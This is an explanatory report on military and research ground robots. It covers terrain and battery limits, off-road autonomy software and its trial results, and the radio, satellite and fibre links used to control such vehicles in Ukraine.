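A major advantage of small vehicles is their lower ground pressure. Halving every dimension of a vehicle divides its weight by eight but its contact area by only four, so the pressure halves. People at the front told Korshak that the robots' biggest strength was probably their ability to go where ordinary vehicles can't. Small robots are also harder to see from the air. Even so, Ukraine's National Guard has now received a car-sized robot that can haul 1.5 tons, according to *Ukraine’s ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026).

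### Soft ground and batteries

The energy a vehicle uses per metre is roughly the force resisting it, divided by the efficiency of its motors and gears. On firm ground, the resistance might be 5% of the vehicle's weight, and in soft soil 15%. Suppose the loaded 500-kilogram robot has a 5-kilowatt-hour battery and 60% of that energy reaches the ground. It can drive about 44 kilometres on firm ground, but only 15 in soft soil. If its tracks slip so much that they turn two metres for every metre the robot moves, its range halves.

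Cold makes this worse. The Ukrainian repairmen estimate that frost can cut range by about 30%. They also described a manufacturer's new battery that lasted 11 kilometres in a trial, though an average mission in their area could be 20. Korshak heard of a range of 80 kilometres, but for an unloaded robot in ideal conditions. Adding batteries helps only up to a point, because the robot has to carry their weight through the same mud.

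Slow travel also uses more energy, because the radio, cameras and computer run for the whole trip. A self-driving system adds to this load. Rana and colleagues report that the computers on full-size autonomous off-road vehicles draw roughly 7 kilowatts, which would empty the example robot's battery in 43 minutes even if the robot never moved. AlphaTruck uses a single small computer board, so a small robot can run on far less power, but it can't use the same hardware as a larger vehicle.

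### What it costs to get stuck

In November 2026, a Ukrainian combat robot got stuck in mud near the Russian border, and two locals on bicycles pulled it out with a rope. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, also reports 31,398 ground-robot missions in October. If even 1% of those ended in mud, over 300 robots would have got stuck that month, most of them without passers-by to pull them out.

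When a ground robot gets stuck, somebody usually has to send another robot or go out to fetch it, and going out exposes people to the danger the robot was supposed to spare them. Meanwhile, the stuck robot may block a narrow route for everything behind it, and drones have time to find it. A wounded soldier on board would be stranded. Some models' motors also burn out after the vehicle gets stuck.

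A robot's risk of getting stuck grows with distance. If it has a 1% chance of getting stuck in each kilometre, it completes a 20-kilometre mission about 82% of the time. At 3% per kilometre, the completion rate drops to about 54%.

An aircraft in trouble can usually climb away or turn back, and the condition of the ground along its route doesn't matter. Soldiers told РБК-Україна that this makes heavy cargo drones particularly valuable when the roads are bad. But an aircraft that breaks down crashes, while a broken ground robot is often still in one piece, which Korshak gives as one reason ground robots survive better than aerial ones.

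### How much terrain explains

Crewed vehicles face the same limits, because a driver doesn't change the strength of wet clay. The Army's 1978 tests covered soft soil, slopes, obstacles and trees long before anyone expected trucks to drive themselves. Armies have long depended on vehicles that sometimes got stuck. Terrain therefore explains why ground robots are slow, have a short range and often fail to arrive, but it doesn't directly explain why somebody has to steer them.

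Terrain doesn't cause all of the unreliability. The commander who complained about black soil also blamed overheating electronics and weak components when robots that had worked in trials failed on their first mission.

Terrain makes driving harder to automate. When the margin between passable and impassable ground is narrow, a small steering error can end the mission, and the driver has to judge things like how firm mud is. Stopping, the ground vehicle's apparent advantage over an aircraft, isn't always safe. Baxter and colleagues give the example of a steep hill of loose soil that a vehicle can climb only if it is already moving fast enough at the bottom. If the software stops the vehicle halfway up, it may not get going again. Aerial scouting reduces this uncertainty. Red Diamond (2025), a US Army publication, notes that Ukraine uses drones to check routes for its ground robots, and Korshak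 describes this as standard procedure.

The test Mukhina reported, in which a robot steered itself along a laser-scanned route, is better evidence on the question. The scan gave the software the shape of the ground in advance but didn't change the ground. The troops had presumably also chosen a route that the robot could physically cross, so the test shows little about how the software would handle an unfamiliar field after rain.

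## How a ground vehicle judges where it can drive, and how well it does

When nobody has scanned the route in advance, the software has to use the vehicle's own sensors to work out which ground is safe to cross. Engineers use the term traversability for whether a vehicle can cross a patch of ground, and at what speed and risk. It depends on the vehicle as much as on the ground.

Self-driving cars mostly avoid this problem because they drive on paved roads. *RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024) points out that recognising lanes, other vehicles and traffic signs is mostly enough there. Off-road vehicles have much more to estimate. DARPA's call for research proposals, *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), lists soil and plants that give way, hundreds of kinds of obstacle, poor maps and a complete lack of driving rules.

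### From the sensors to the steering

X-Racer, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is one example of the software that Frey and colleagues describe in detail. It drives an off-road buggy at up to 15 metres per second towards a series of goal positions, without relying on satellite positioning or a precise map made in advance.

The buggy carries four cameras and three lidars. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points that shows the shape of the surroundings. It makes ten sweeps a second, and the points get sparser with distance. The cameras add colour and texture. The sensors and computers on DARPA's test buggies collected four terabytes of data an hour, according to DARPA (2022).

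The software then estimates the vehicle's position by lining up each lidar sweep with earlier ones to calculate how far the vehicle has moved and turned. Gyroscopes and accelerometers track its motion between sweeps. The estimate slowly drifts, but to avoid a rock the vehicle only needs its position relative to the rock. AlphaTruck, the one-fifth-scale research truck, uses the same approach. Rana and colleagues left out wheel sensors because a slipping wheel measures distance poorly at high speed.

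To build the terrain map, the software first uses a neural network to label the camera images with categories such as trail, vegetation, rock and sky. It attaches those labels to the matching lidar points, throws away points that look like dust, and adds the rest to a three-dimensional grid around the vehicle. The grid measures 100 by 100 by 30 metres and has 37.5 million 20-centimetre cells. The lowest occupied cell in each column gives a first estimate of the ground's height, and hand-written rules correct it where plants hide the ground. Under another rule, the software ignores branches more than 2.5 metres up so that the vehicle can drive under trees.

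X-Racer next estimates how traversable the ground is. For each 20-centimetre square, it calculates the slope, the roughness and any sudden step up or down, and adds a risk for labels such as rock. It also records how many lidar points fell nearby, because the estimate is less certain where there are few points. Each square therefore has a range of possible risks, which the software reduces to a single number, the conditional value at risk, by averaging only the worst outcomes.

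Suppose one square has a 90% chance of a risk of 0.1 and a 10% chance of a risk of 1, while another has a visible bump with a certain risk of 0.3. The uncertain square has the lower average risk, at 0.19. But its average over the worst fifth of outcomes is 0.55, compared with 0.3 for the bump, so a vehicle using that measure drives over the bump.

These numbers form the cost map, a grid of cells around the vehicle, each with an estimate of how bad it would be to drive there. X-Racer's map has 250,000 cells with values from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

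Thirty times a second, the planner uses the cost map to choose a path for the next five seconds. It simulates many slightly different sequences of steering and throttle, rules out those that would hit something or roll the vehicle over, and steers towards the ones with the best scores. AlphaTruck's planner tries 600 sequences at a time but looks only two seconds ahead. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, calculate the score of a path $\tau$ as

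$$f(\tau) = \sum_{x \in \tau} \Big[ C(x) + K_1\,\mathbb{1}\{v(x) > S(x)\} \Big] + K_2\,\lVert x_T - x_G \rVert$$

and choose the path with the lowest score. Here $C(x)$ is the cost at each point $x$ along the path, $v(x)$ is the vehicle's speed and $S(x)$ is the speed limit the software has set there. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one wherever the vehicle would break that limit, and $K_1$ is so large that any such path loses. The last term is the distance from the end of the path to the goal.

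The weight $K_2$ determines how much risk the vehicle accepts to make progress. Suppose a path through brush has a total cost of 12 and ends 30 metres from the goal, while a path along a trail has a cost of 4 and ends 45 metres from it. With $K_2$ at 0.5, the vehicle takes the trail, which scores 26.5 against 27 for the brush (lower is better). With $K_2$ at 1, it takes the brush, which scores 42 against 49. No single setting is right for every mission, because a vehicle carrying a wounded soldier should probably accept more risk than one carrying water.

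Finally, a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The vehicle keeps moving while the computers work, so each command is slightly out of date. AlphaTruck followed a circle much more accurately after its developers corrected for that delay.

An aircraft at 300 metres needs little more than the position estimate and the controller, because most of the steps between them are there to handle driving on the ground.

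The cost map is also a simplification. Majhor and Bos (2025), in *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain*, point out that it can't properly represent a slope that is safe to climb from one direction but not from another, or a path that runs under a bridge. Their planner works directly on the lidar points and checks how the vehicle would tilt at each position. This accounts for the direction of approach, but lidar points still don't show whether the ground is soft.

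### Why shape alone misleads

A lidar pulse bounces off a stem of grass much as it does off a rock, so a metre of tall grass can look like a solid wall. Triest and colleagues call this a well-known failure of systems that judge the ground by its shape. In a meadow, a vehicle with such a system may refuse to move or take a long detour around grass it could have driven through.

Software that is less sensitive to bumps is more likely to mistake obstacles for ground. Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, uses a filter to separate the ground from objects standing on it. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes a test of this filter on rough ground. With one group of settings the filter classed uneven ground as obstacles, and with another it classed small rocks as ground. A different filter, GSeg3D, correctly separated a mannequin, a vehicle and plants from the uneven ground. But ground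 that a filter identifies correctly can still be unsafe to drive on.

Overbye and Saripalli (2023), in *Radar-Only Off-Road Local Navigation*, note that radar passes through dust and light plant cover and has a longer range than lidar. Their vehicle drove 350 metres at 2.5 metres per second using only radar to estimate the ground surface. The drive was short and fairly slow, but it shows that a vehicle doesn't have to treat every bush as solid.

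Labelling objects in camera images also helps, but only if the software has a label for the obstacle. Stuart Young, who ran DARPA's off-road programme, gave barbed wire as an example in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*. The software had no category for it, and a thin wire reflects few laser pulses. But Young said a bombed-out vehicle was pretty easy to deal with because the robot could go around it.

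### Stopping in time for a ditch

The faster a vehicle drives, the further ahead it has to detect hazards. On level ground its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the delay before the brakes act, $\mu$ is the friction between the tyres and the ground, and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. At 11.2 metres per second (25 miles per hour), with a delay of half a second and a friction of 0.4, the vehicle travels 5.6 metres before it starts to brake and another 16 while braking, or about 22 metres altogether. If wet ground halves the friction, the total is 38 metres. On a 10-degree downhill slope with the original friction, it is 35 metres.

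Half a second is a realistic delay, since X-Racer took over 500 milliseconds to turn sensor data into a traversability estimate. Frey and colleagues say that this limited its maximum speed. Their newer system, RoadRunner, replaces several of the steps with one neural network and takes 140 milliseconds, which would shorten the stopping distance in the example by 4 metres. Faster computers can't shorten the other 16 metres, which depend on the ground and the brakes.

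A rock is fairly easy to detect at such distances, but a ditch is much harder. A ditch is a negative obstacle, meaning a hazard below ground level, and from a distance its near edge hides almost all of it. Suppose the sensor is 2 metres above the ground and a ditch 1 metre wide begins 20 metres ahead. The line of sight that just clears the near edge drops 10 centimetres for each metre, so it meets the far wall 10 centimetres below the surface. The sensor can detect only the part of the wall above that point, however deep the ditch is.

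From the sensor, the visible strip of wall covers about 0.27 degrees. A rock 1 metre high at the same distance covers about 2.8 degrees, roughly ten times as much. A lidar with beams a third of a degree apart could miss the strip completely. For a sensor at height $h$ and a ditch of width $w$ at distance $d$, the angle is approximately

$$\theta \approx \frac{hw}{d^2}$$

while the angle of a rock shrinks only in proportion to $1/d$. Doubling the distance therefore makes the rock look half as tall but cuts the visible part of the ditch to a quarter of the angle.

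Ditches are harder to detect with a low sensor, although small robots are usually slow enough to compensate. A robot with a sensor half a metre up could detect only 2.5 centimetres of a ditch's far wall from 20 metres away. But at 10 kilometres an hour, about the top speed Korshak heard of in Ukraine, the robot needs only 2.4 metres to stop on the same assumptions, and from that distance it could detect 21 centimetres of the wall. Open ditches are therefore mainly a problem for fast vehicles, and they can't explain by themselves why slow robots still have drivers. Both fast and slow vehicles can fail to detect a ditch full of grass or snow.

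Another method is to look for gaps in the lidar data. If the points on the ground stop and start again further on, there may be a hole in between. *STEP* (2023), a paper on robots built for a DARPA competition in caves and tunnels, reports that this rule alone caused many false alarms. When a robot turned a corner into a new room, the lidar had not yet covered the floor, so the software marked the unscanned patches as holes. The fix was to wait until the robot had scanned the area from several positions for long enough, which a vehicle moving at 11 metres per second has little time to do.

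Researchers have worked on detecting negative obstacles since at least 2007. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020) cites detection methods from that year onward.

After detecting a ditch, a vehicle must still decide whether to cross it and how fast. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) puts the safe speed for crossing a ditch at 1 to 3 metres per second, for a vehicle that normally drove at 7 to 10. In its tests, a method based only on shape treated every ditch as equally bad and made the vehicle slow down too much, whereas a human driver would take a shallow dip faster than a deep one.

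### Learning from drivers and from experience

Engineers used to write rules for all this by hand, and X-Racer still had many of them. They can instead train a neural network on examples, but people have to label them, and there are far fewer recordings of off-road driving than of city streets. "We'll never have enough", Young said of the data. Developers have therefore looked for ways to get training examples without human labelling.

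Software can learn a cost map from recordings of human drivers through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a map that would make the human's route the best choice. The software starts with a rough map, plans a path on it and compares this path with the one the human took. It then lowers the cost where the human drove and raises it where only the planned path went, and repeats this over many recordings until the two paths roughly agree. If people regularly drive through tall grass and go round bushes, the software learns to treat them differently without anyone having labelled either. Training the software only to reproduce the driver's steering wouldn't produce a cost map that a planner can use.

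Triest and colleagues trained their system this way. They had about four hours of driving, recorded in all four seasons at two sites. They trained on about half of it and kept the rest, including everything from the second site, for testing. The system also learned from the drivers how fast to go in each place. But good drivers rarely make mistakes, so the recordings show that they avoided a patch of ground but not what would have happened there. They may have avoided it only because the trail was faster.

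Training examples can also come from data the vehicle records later in the drive. A cactus 40 metres away might produce only a few lidar points, but its shape is clear once the vehicle is closer. To train RoadRunner, Frey and colleagues combined X-Racer's maps from a 60-second window, then taught the network to predict the combined map from what the sensors had recorded at a single moment. The network learned to recognise a hazard in the camera image before the lidar had measured it properly.

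RoadRunner's squared error in estimating traversability was 52% lower than X-Racer's. But the comparison used X-Racer's own later estimates as the correct answers, so if X-Racer misjudges mud even from close up, RoadRunner will learn the same mistake.

A vehicle can also learn from where it has driven. If it crossed a patch of ground without getting stuck, that patch counts as safe. In *FLINT*, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of this idea. Labelling only the strip under the wheels worked worst. The network did much better when software extended the label to the rest of the same surface, so that a strip driven across a dirt road made the whole road count as safe. For most surfaces, the better versions didn't count undriven ground as unsafe, because avoiding a patch of grass on one drive is weak evidence that grass is unsafe.

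They also warn that labels depend on the abilities of the vehicle that made them. A heavy vehicle can crush a bush and label it safe, but a small robot trained on that label may get stuck in a similar bush. The warning applies to their own experiment, which used training recordings from an all-terrain vehicle and tested a much smaller robot. The robot still drove fairly well, perhaps because the route had few places where the difference between the vehicles mattered.

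All these methods can fail on objects that were missing from the training data. When Triest and colleagues put traffic cones on a trail, one version of their software planned a path straight through them. The version that considered the worst outcomes, as X-Racer does, went round them. It also became more cautious as the vehicle sped up and less cautious when the vehicle was making little progress. This seems a sensible way to handle unfamiliar objects, although a test with a few cones is limited evidence.

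The cost maps in X-Racer and TravSUITE end about 50 metres from the vehicle, so even with a perfect map, a vehicle can follow good ground into a dead end. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026) trained a network to use an ordinary camera image to pick out promising directions beyond that range. They used satellite pictures in training to work out which directions had led somewhere, but the vehicle didn't need them when driving. The network has no memory, so the vehicle can't go back to an opening once it is out of view.

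### From PerceptOR to RACER

DARPA has paid for off-road driving research for more than two decades. In the early 2000s its PerceptOR programme fitted cameras and lidars to off-road vehicles. The software relied mainly on hand-written rules and, according to Frey and colleagues, didn't cope with the variety of off-road terrain. A successor programme, Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles, brought in machine learning. One of its teams used reliable measurements of the shape of nearby ground to train software that judged ground from camera images, an early version of the methods researchers use now.

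DARPA's Grand Challenges were races for driverless vehicles. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) recounts that no vehicle finished the 2004 course, which ran 240 kilometres between Las Vegas and Los Angeles. Several finished the next year. The winner, Stanford University's car Stanley, covered about 212 kilometres in just under seven hours. It used a camera to find the road, lasers to measure it close up, radar for longer distances and GPS for its position.

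Stanley averaged about 8.5 metres per second, but according to DARPA's 2020 call for proposals, earlier Pentagon systems had averaged at most 2.5 metres per second in complex off-road terrain. The main reason is probably the route. Frey and colleagues describe the leading Grand Challenge vehicles as following perfectly planned routes under GPS guidance. Stanley had to stay on a desert road that somebody else had chosen, while a military vehicle crossing open country has to find its own way.

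DARPA started the Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency programme, or RACER, to close this gap. It wanted software to stop limiting speed, so that only the sensors, the vehicle and safety would. Young told AFCEA that the initial goal was to keep up with an M1 Abrams tank, which Young estimated averages about 28 kilometres an hour (7.8 metres per second) off-road. DARPA gave each team the same buggies, sensors and computers, so differences in the results came mostly from the software.

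In the first phase, in the Californian desert, the vehicles made over 40 two-mile runs at up to 20 miles per hour, according to Army Technology. Experiment 3, in March 2023, was the first with nobody inside, though a safety operator followed in another vehicle. HSToday reported that the teams completed more than 55 runs of roughly four to 11 miles in the Mojave Desert, covering 246 miles in 24.6 hours. The vehicles reached about 25 miles per hour but averaged only 10, or 4.5 metres per second. That is nearly twice the old average, though still well below the tank's.

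Experiment 4, in Texas in late 2023, was a better test of unfamiliar ground. The teams had never driven there or received sensor data from the area, and they got no practice before the official courses. They completed over 30 runs and 150 miles at up to 30 miles per hour, among trees, creek crossings and ditches hidden by vegetation, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). Night runs went equally well. A 12-ton tracked vehicle also drove over 30 miles, but it followed set routes to test its basic controls.

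The programme ended with trials alongside soldiers. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes an October 2025 exercise where Army engineers used the tracked vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, a cavalry regiment playing the enemy in a training exercise sent the buggies on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA says the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in the autumn trials. Soldiers were using the system in something like a realistic mission, a clear advance on timed runs around a course.

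Young also said that retraining the software for a new environment, which normally takes weeks, now takes a day. This would matter a lot to an army moving from desert to forest. DARPA doesn't say how well the vehicles drove after a day's retraining or how much new data it needed. Someone presumably has to collect that data in the new environment first. A thaw can also change the ground in less time than the retraining takes.

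DARPA's announcements about Experiments 3 and 4 and the final trials don't include an intervention rate. The agency must have measured one, because its goals for the second phase included fewer interventions. Young said after Experiment 3 that the teams had reduced their interaction with the vehicles, but without a count, 246 miles could have involved five takeovers or 500. RACER is strong evidence that software can drive quickly over varied ground, but only weak evidence of how long it can do so alone.

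### The 2026 trials

Several academic papers from 2026 give the numbers that DARPA's announcements leave out, though for much shorter courses. Most compare several versions of the software, so the table shows the lowest and highest numbers of interventions.

| Trial | Vehicle | Course | Average speed | Fewest interventions | Most interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonilla and colleagues | Small wheeled robot | About 1.1 km, forest and gravel | 0.6 m/s | 3 | 8 |
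| Triest and colleagues | Full-size all-terrain vehicle | About 1.4 km, snow, on and off trails | 4.3–5.2 m/s | 1 | 4 |
| Sivaprakasam and colleagues | Full-size all-terrain vehicle | Five courses, just over 1.5 km in total | About 3–4.6 m/s | 2 | 16 |
| Rana and colleagues | One-fifth-scale truck | Length not reported | 6–10 m/s (range) | Not reported | Not reported |

The best versions needed help about every 400 to 1,400 metres. At one intervention per 1,400 metres, a 20-kilometre supply run would need about 14 interventions.

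The rows can't be read as a ranking, partly because the trials had different rules for interventions. Bonilla and colleagues counted every time the operator switched off the autonomous mode. In the snow trial, the safety operator could intervene only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle had stopped making progress. Sivaprakasam and colleagues also counted an intervention when the vehicle committed to a dead end. It did so repeatedly without the long-range network, which accounts for much of the difference between 16 interventions and 2.

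Another problem is that the numbers are small. The best self-trained version of FLINT and the one trained on human labels differed by three interventions to seven on a single run, which could easily be luck. In the snow trial, two versions needed one intervention each. The cautious version averaged 4.5 metres per second and hit nothing, while an older design with a hand-written cost formula averaged 5.2 but had a collision. One run each isn't enough to say which is better.

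FLINT's best version drove 99% of the route by itself, but it moved at less than walking pace and needed help about every 375 metres. It used a single camera and an ordinary processor with no graphics chip. A slow robot can apparently manage without the expensive sensors and computers on DARPA's buggies, though these may be necessary for speed.

AlphaTruck is the fastest of the four. Its developers put its speed limit at about 10 metres per second, because above that the sensor data smears and the sensors don't reach far enough ahead. They also report that heat slowed the computer enough to cause navigation errors and that direct sunlight blinded the camera. Without a course length or an intervention count, its speed is weak evidence of reliability.

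Vehicles do much better when they get the map in advance. Majhor and Bos mapped their test area by driving a small robot around it by remote control, then had the robot plan and drive routes by itself. It succeeded in all 30 field trials and in 98% of 30,000 simulated ones. The field result is encouraging, though 30 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. In the rollover tests, Baxter and colleagues also gave their vehicle the terrain and obstacles beforehand, and its only sensor was a satellite and inertial unit accurate to a few centimetres.

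These tests suggest that planning and steering work better than perception, which fits the Ukrainian robot's 20-kilometre drive along a scanned route. The comparison is imperfect because the mapped trials also used different vehicles and easier tasks. The simulated routes, for instance, were only 35 metres long in a straight line.

None of the 2026 trials involved an enemy, and a safety operator could step in when the software failed. Waiting a minute for help does little harm on a test site, but near a front line the vehicle could be lost in that time. If a robot needs help every kilometre or so, someone has to be ready to take over throughout the trip, with a data link that works wherever the robot stops.

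## Keeping a data link to a vehicle on the ground

Anyone driving a robot remotely needs a continuous stream of video from it and a way to send steering commands back. This link is harder to maintain with a ground robot than with an aircraft or boat, mostly because the robot's antenna is only about a metre above the ground.

### Why low antennas lose the signal

Radios that carry live video use frequencies at which the waves travel in nearly straight lines, so at long range the curve of the Earth blocks them. On a perfectly smooth Earth, the maximum distance in kilometres is

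$$d = 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights of the two antennas in metres, according to OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator*. The formula allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly downwards. A telecommunications glossary entry, ATIS's *radio horizon range (RHR)*, makes the same allowance by using an Earth radius a third larger than the real one.

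If the operator's antenna is 2 metres up and the robot's is 1 metre up, the radio horizon limits the link to about 10 kilometres. For an aircraft at 100 metres, the limit is 47 kilometres. Putting the operator's antenna on a 10-metre mast extends the robot's limit to only 17 kilometres, and a mast near the front line is easy to spot.

The sea is fairly close to the smooth surface that the formula assumes, but land usually isn't. The straight line between the two low antennas is never more than 2 metres above flat ground, so a 3-metre bank of earth anywhere along it blocks it, as do hills, woods and houses. Some of the signal still bends over the obstacle or bounces off something else, but it arrives much weaker. Lower frequencies get through obstacles better, but Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurements and Modeling of Air-Ground Integrated Channel in Forest Environment*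 that they carry less data, so a frequency that gets through a wood may not carry enough for video.

Even on flat, open ground the signal fades quickly. In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance. Near the ground, a second copy of the signal bounces off the surface and reaches the receiver by a path of almost the same length. The reflection turns the wave upside down, so the two copies largely cancel out. At long range, the received power is roughly

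$$P_r \approx P_t\,G\,\frac{h_1^2 h_2^2}{d^4}$$

where $P_t$ is the transmitted power, $G$ is the combined gain of the antennas, and $d$ is now in metres. Doubling the distance therefore leaves a sixteenth of the power instead of a quarter. At 2.4 gigahertz, a common frequency for civilian drones, the faster decline starts after about 200 metres for the operator and robot in the example. At 5 kilometres the robot's signal is about 600 times weaker than it would be in free space. For the aircraft at 100 metres, the faster decline doesn't start until about 20 kilometres.

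The formula also contains the square of each antenna's height, so a robot whose antenna drops to half its height loses three-quarters of its signal. *Very near ground radio frequency propagation measurements and analysis for military applications*, a 1999 paper from the US Naval Academy, reports a similar loss with soldiers' radios. The signal fell by as much as 16.8 decibels, a factor of about 48, when a soldier went from crouching to lying down. Those antennas were 3 to 28 centimetres off the ground, lower than on most robots, but a robot that drives into a ditch has much the same problem.

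### Driving by delayed video

A data link always slightly delays both the video the operator sees and the vehicle's response to commands. At 10 kilometres an hour, a vehicle with a total delay of 300 milliseconds travels 0.8 metres before a correction takes effect, enough to put a track over the edge of a narrow path. If the video freezes for two seconds, the vehicle travels 5.6 metres while the operator can't see where it is going, and further while the operator reacts.

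An aircraft's autopilot would hold its course for those two seconds, but a ground robot without driving software can only keep moving blindly or stop.

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which people steered a mobile robot with different amounts of delay. Their speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds of delay. Judging from the reported statistics, there were only ten operators, so shorter delays may also impair performance by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

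In a test of remote driving over a mobile network, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the steering usually responded quickly but could lag by up to 750 milliseconds. According to the paper, the system is safe only below 20 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the vehicle would travel 4.2 metres during the longest lag. The vehicle's own steering system caused much of the lag, so a better radio link wouldn't remove all of it. Ukrainian robots rarely exceed 10 kilometres an hour, so their drivers can probably cope with a short, steady delay. Repeated interruptions are worse, because the driver has to keep stopping and working out where the robot is.

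Even perfect video gives a driver a poor sense of depth. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, described to the Modern War Institute how he spent nearly forty minutes driving a Talon robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb in Afghanistan in 2013. The robot had four cameras, but none showed clearly what the tracks were about to hit. Every few metres Rivero stopped, switched between the cameras and tried to work out the shape of the ground, while the rest of the team waited in the open. They eventually had to raise a camera on a mast above their armoured vehicle to get a proper view.

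Rivero's team also regularly lost contact with the robot when it went behind a building or into a ditch. This was their most common cause of mission failure, and the team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand. The operators were close by and bomb disposal is slow work, so neither extreme range nor high speed caused the problem.

Russia had similar trouble with the Uran-9, an armed robot the size of a small tank, in trials in Syria. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at the Russian defence ministry, reported the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Operators could control the robot reliably only within 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*. The intended range was several kilometres according to AFPC, a Washington think tank, and about 2,800 metres according to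 Task & Purpose.

Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) gives a control range of 33 to 54 metres around high-rise buildings, almost certainly by mistake, since the other accounts of Anisimov's findings give 300 to 500 metres. It also reports that operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, which is long enough for an enemy to walk up to the robot. But the Uran-9 also had trouble with its gun and couldn't fire while moving, so the trial would have failed even with a perfect link.

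### Relays, satellites and cables

A relay aircraft compensates for low antennas by receiving the signal high up and passing it on. David Kirichenko reported for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the robots of one company in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade normally have a range of about 7 kilometres. A small aircraft carrying a transmitter extends this to 30. Both figures are below the smooth-Earth limits in the example, as expected over real ground. The aircraft needs a crew and has to land when its battery runs low, and if Russian forces shoot it down, the robot loses its link.

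Relays also work less well when the robot is under trees. Xiao and colleagues measured signals in two forests in Inner Mongolia, using ground antennas 1.8 metres high and a transmitter on a drone. Tree crowns weakened the signal from the drone more than trunks weakened the signal between ground antennas. In one of their models, the signal weakened with distance to the power of 2.6 between ground antennas and 2.8 to 3.5 from the drone. These measurements covered hundreds of metres. Over several kilometres of woodland, however, a ground signal has to pass trees the whole way, while a signal from an aircraft passes through crowns only near the robot. A relay should therefore still work better than a ground link at long range, particularly if it flies high enough for the signal to come down steeply.

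In a mesh network, each radio can pass on data for the others, so the network can route around a lost radio. Volodymyr Stepanets of the communications firm SkyLinker argues for such networks in *How Can MANET Reduce Dependence on Starlink?* (2026). He writes that a Ukrainian position that loses its satellite terminal can currently go blind even if its neighbours have a working one a hundred metres away. The 92nd's company uses mesh radios, and sometimes sends a second robot forward to act as a relay.

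Each extra relay adds delay, and radios that share a channel have to take turns transmitting, so a chain can carry less video than a single link. Long chains also fail more often. A 20-kilometre route with 7-kilometre hops needs two relays between the operator and the robot. If each of the three hops works 95% of the time, independently, the chain works only 86% of the time.

A satellite terminal has almost unlimited range, and since it points upwards, a hill between the robot and the operator doesn't matter. Delay depends on the height of the orbit. A signal takes about 0.24 seconds to go up to a geostationary satellite, 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and back down. Video from the robot and a command in reply each make that trip, which takes almost half a second in total before any other delay. Starlink's satellites orbit at roughly 550 kilometres, where the same two trips can take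 less than a hundredth of a second. Ground equipment adds more delay, but the distance to the satellite no longer rules out comfortable remote driving.

Starlink is much less dependable in woods or under jamming. Eugene, the company commander Kirichenko interviewed, once navigated for another unit that relied on Starlink alone. The unit's robot was carrying a wounded soldier through the kill zone, the strip along the front where drones quickly find and strike anything that moves. The connection dropped every five metres, and the robot took two and a half hours to cover 1.7 kilometres.

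Taken literally, that is about 340 interruptions, or one every 26 seconds. At a steady 5 kilometres an hour the trip would have taken about 20 minutes, so the bad link exposed the wounded soldier to drones for more than seven times as long. Eugene put the robot's survival down to luck and guessed that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. This is one experienced person's estimate, but it shows how a bad link can cause the loss of a robot without anyone recording the link as the cause.

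Eugene blamed trees and jamming. A Starlink terminal uses satellite positioning to locate itself and connect, so jamming the positioning signal can cut the data link as well as deprive the crew of the robot's position. Eugene's operators navigate by landmarks and by video from a small drone overhead. On the supply run Kirichenko described, one soldier drove the robot while another navigated. Rivero adds that Starlink terminals in Ukraine often provide as little as 10 megabits per second, which makes the video poor. That speed should be enough for one decent video feed, so the poor quality may come from several cameras sharing the connection or from the speed dropping further.

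The provider can also change the service. In October 2026 SpaceX restricted Ukraine's use of Starshield, the military version of Starlink, without warning and at the White House's request, according to *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi. Moving terminals began to lose their connections above a certain speed. Militarnyi reports limits between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour on different vehicles. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes a limit of 160 that fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and then rose again. Ground robots were too slow to be affected, but a provider that can cut off fast drones could presumably cut off slow robots too.

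Replacing Starlink would take time. Stepanets considers Eutelsat OneWeb the only similar network already available in Ukraine, but it can serve far fewer terminals than Starlink, and most of its terminals are heavier and more expensive.

Optical fibre avoids radio jamming. The robot unreels a thin cable as it drives, and the cable carries clear video with almost no delay, even from behind a hill. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the cable limits how far the robot can go and that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. A ground robot also leaves its cable where the next vehicle may drive over it, and discarded fibre from drones already jams wheels and tracks at the front.

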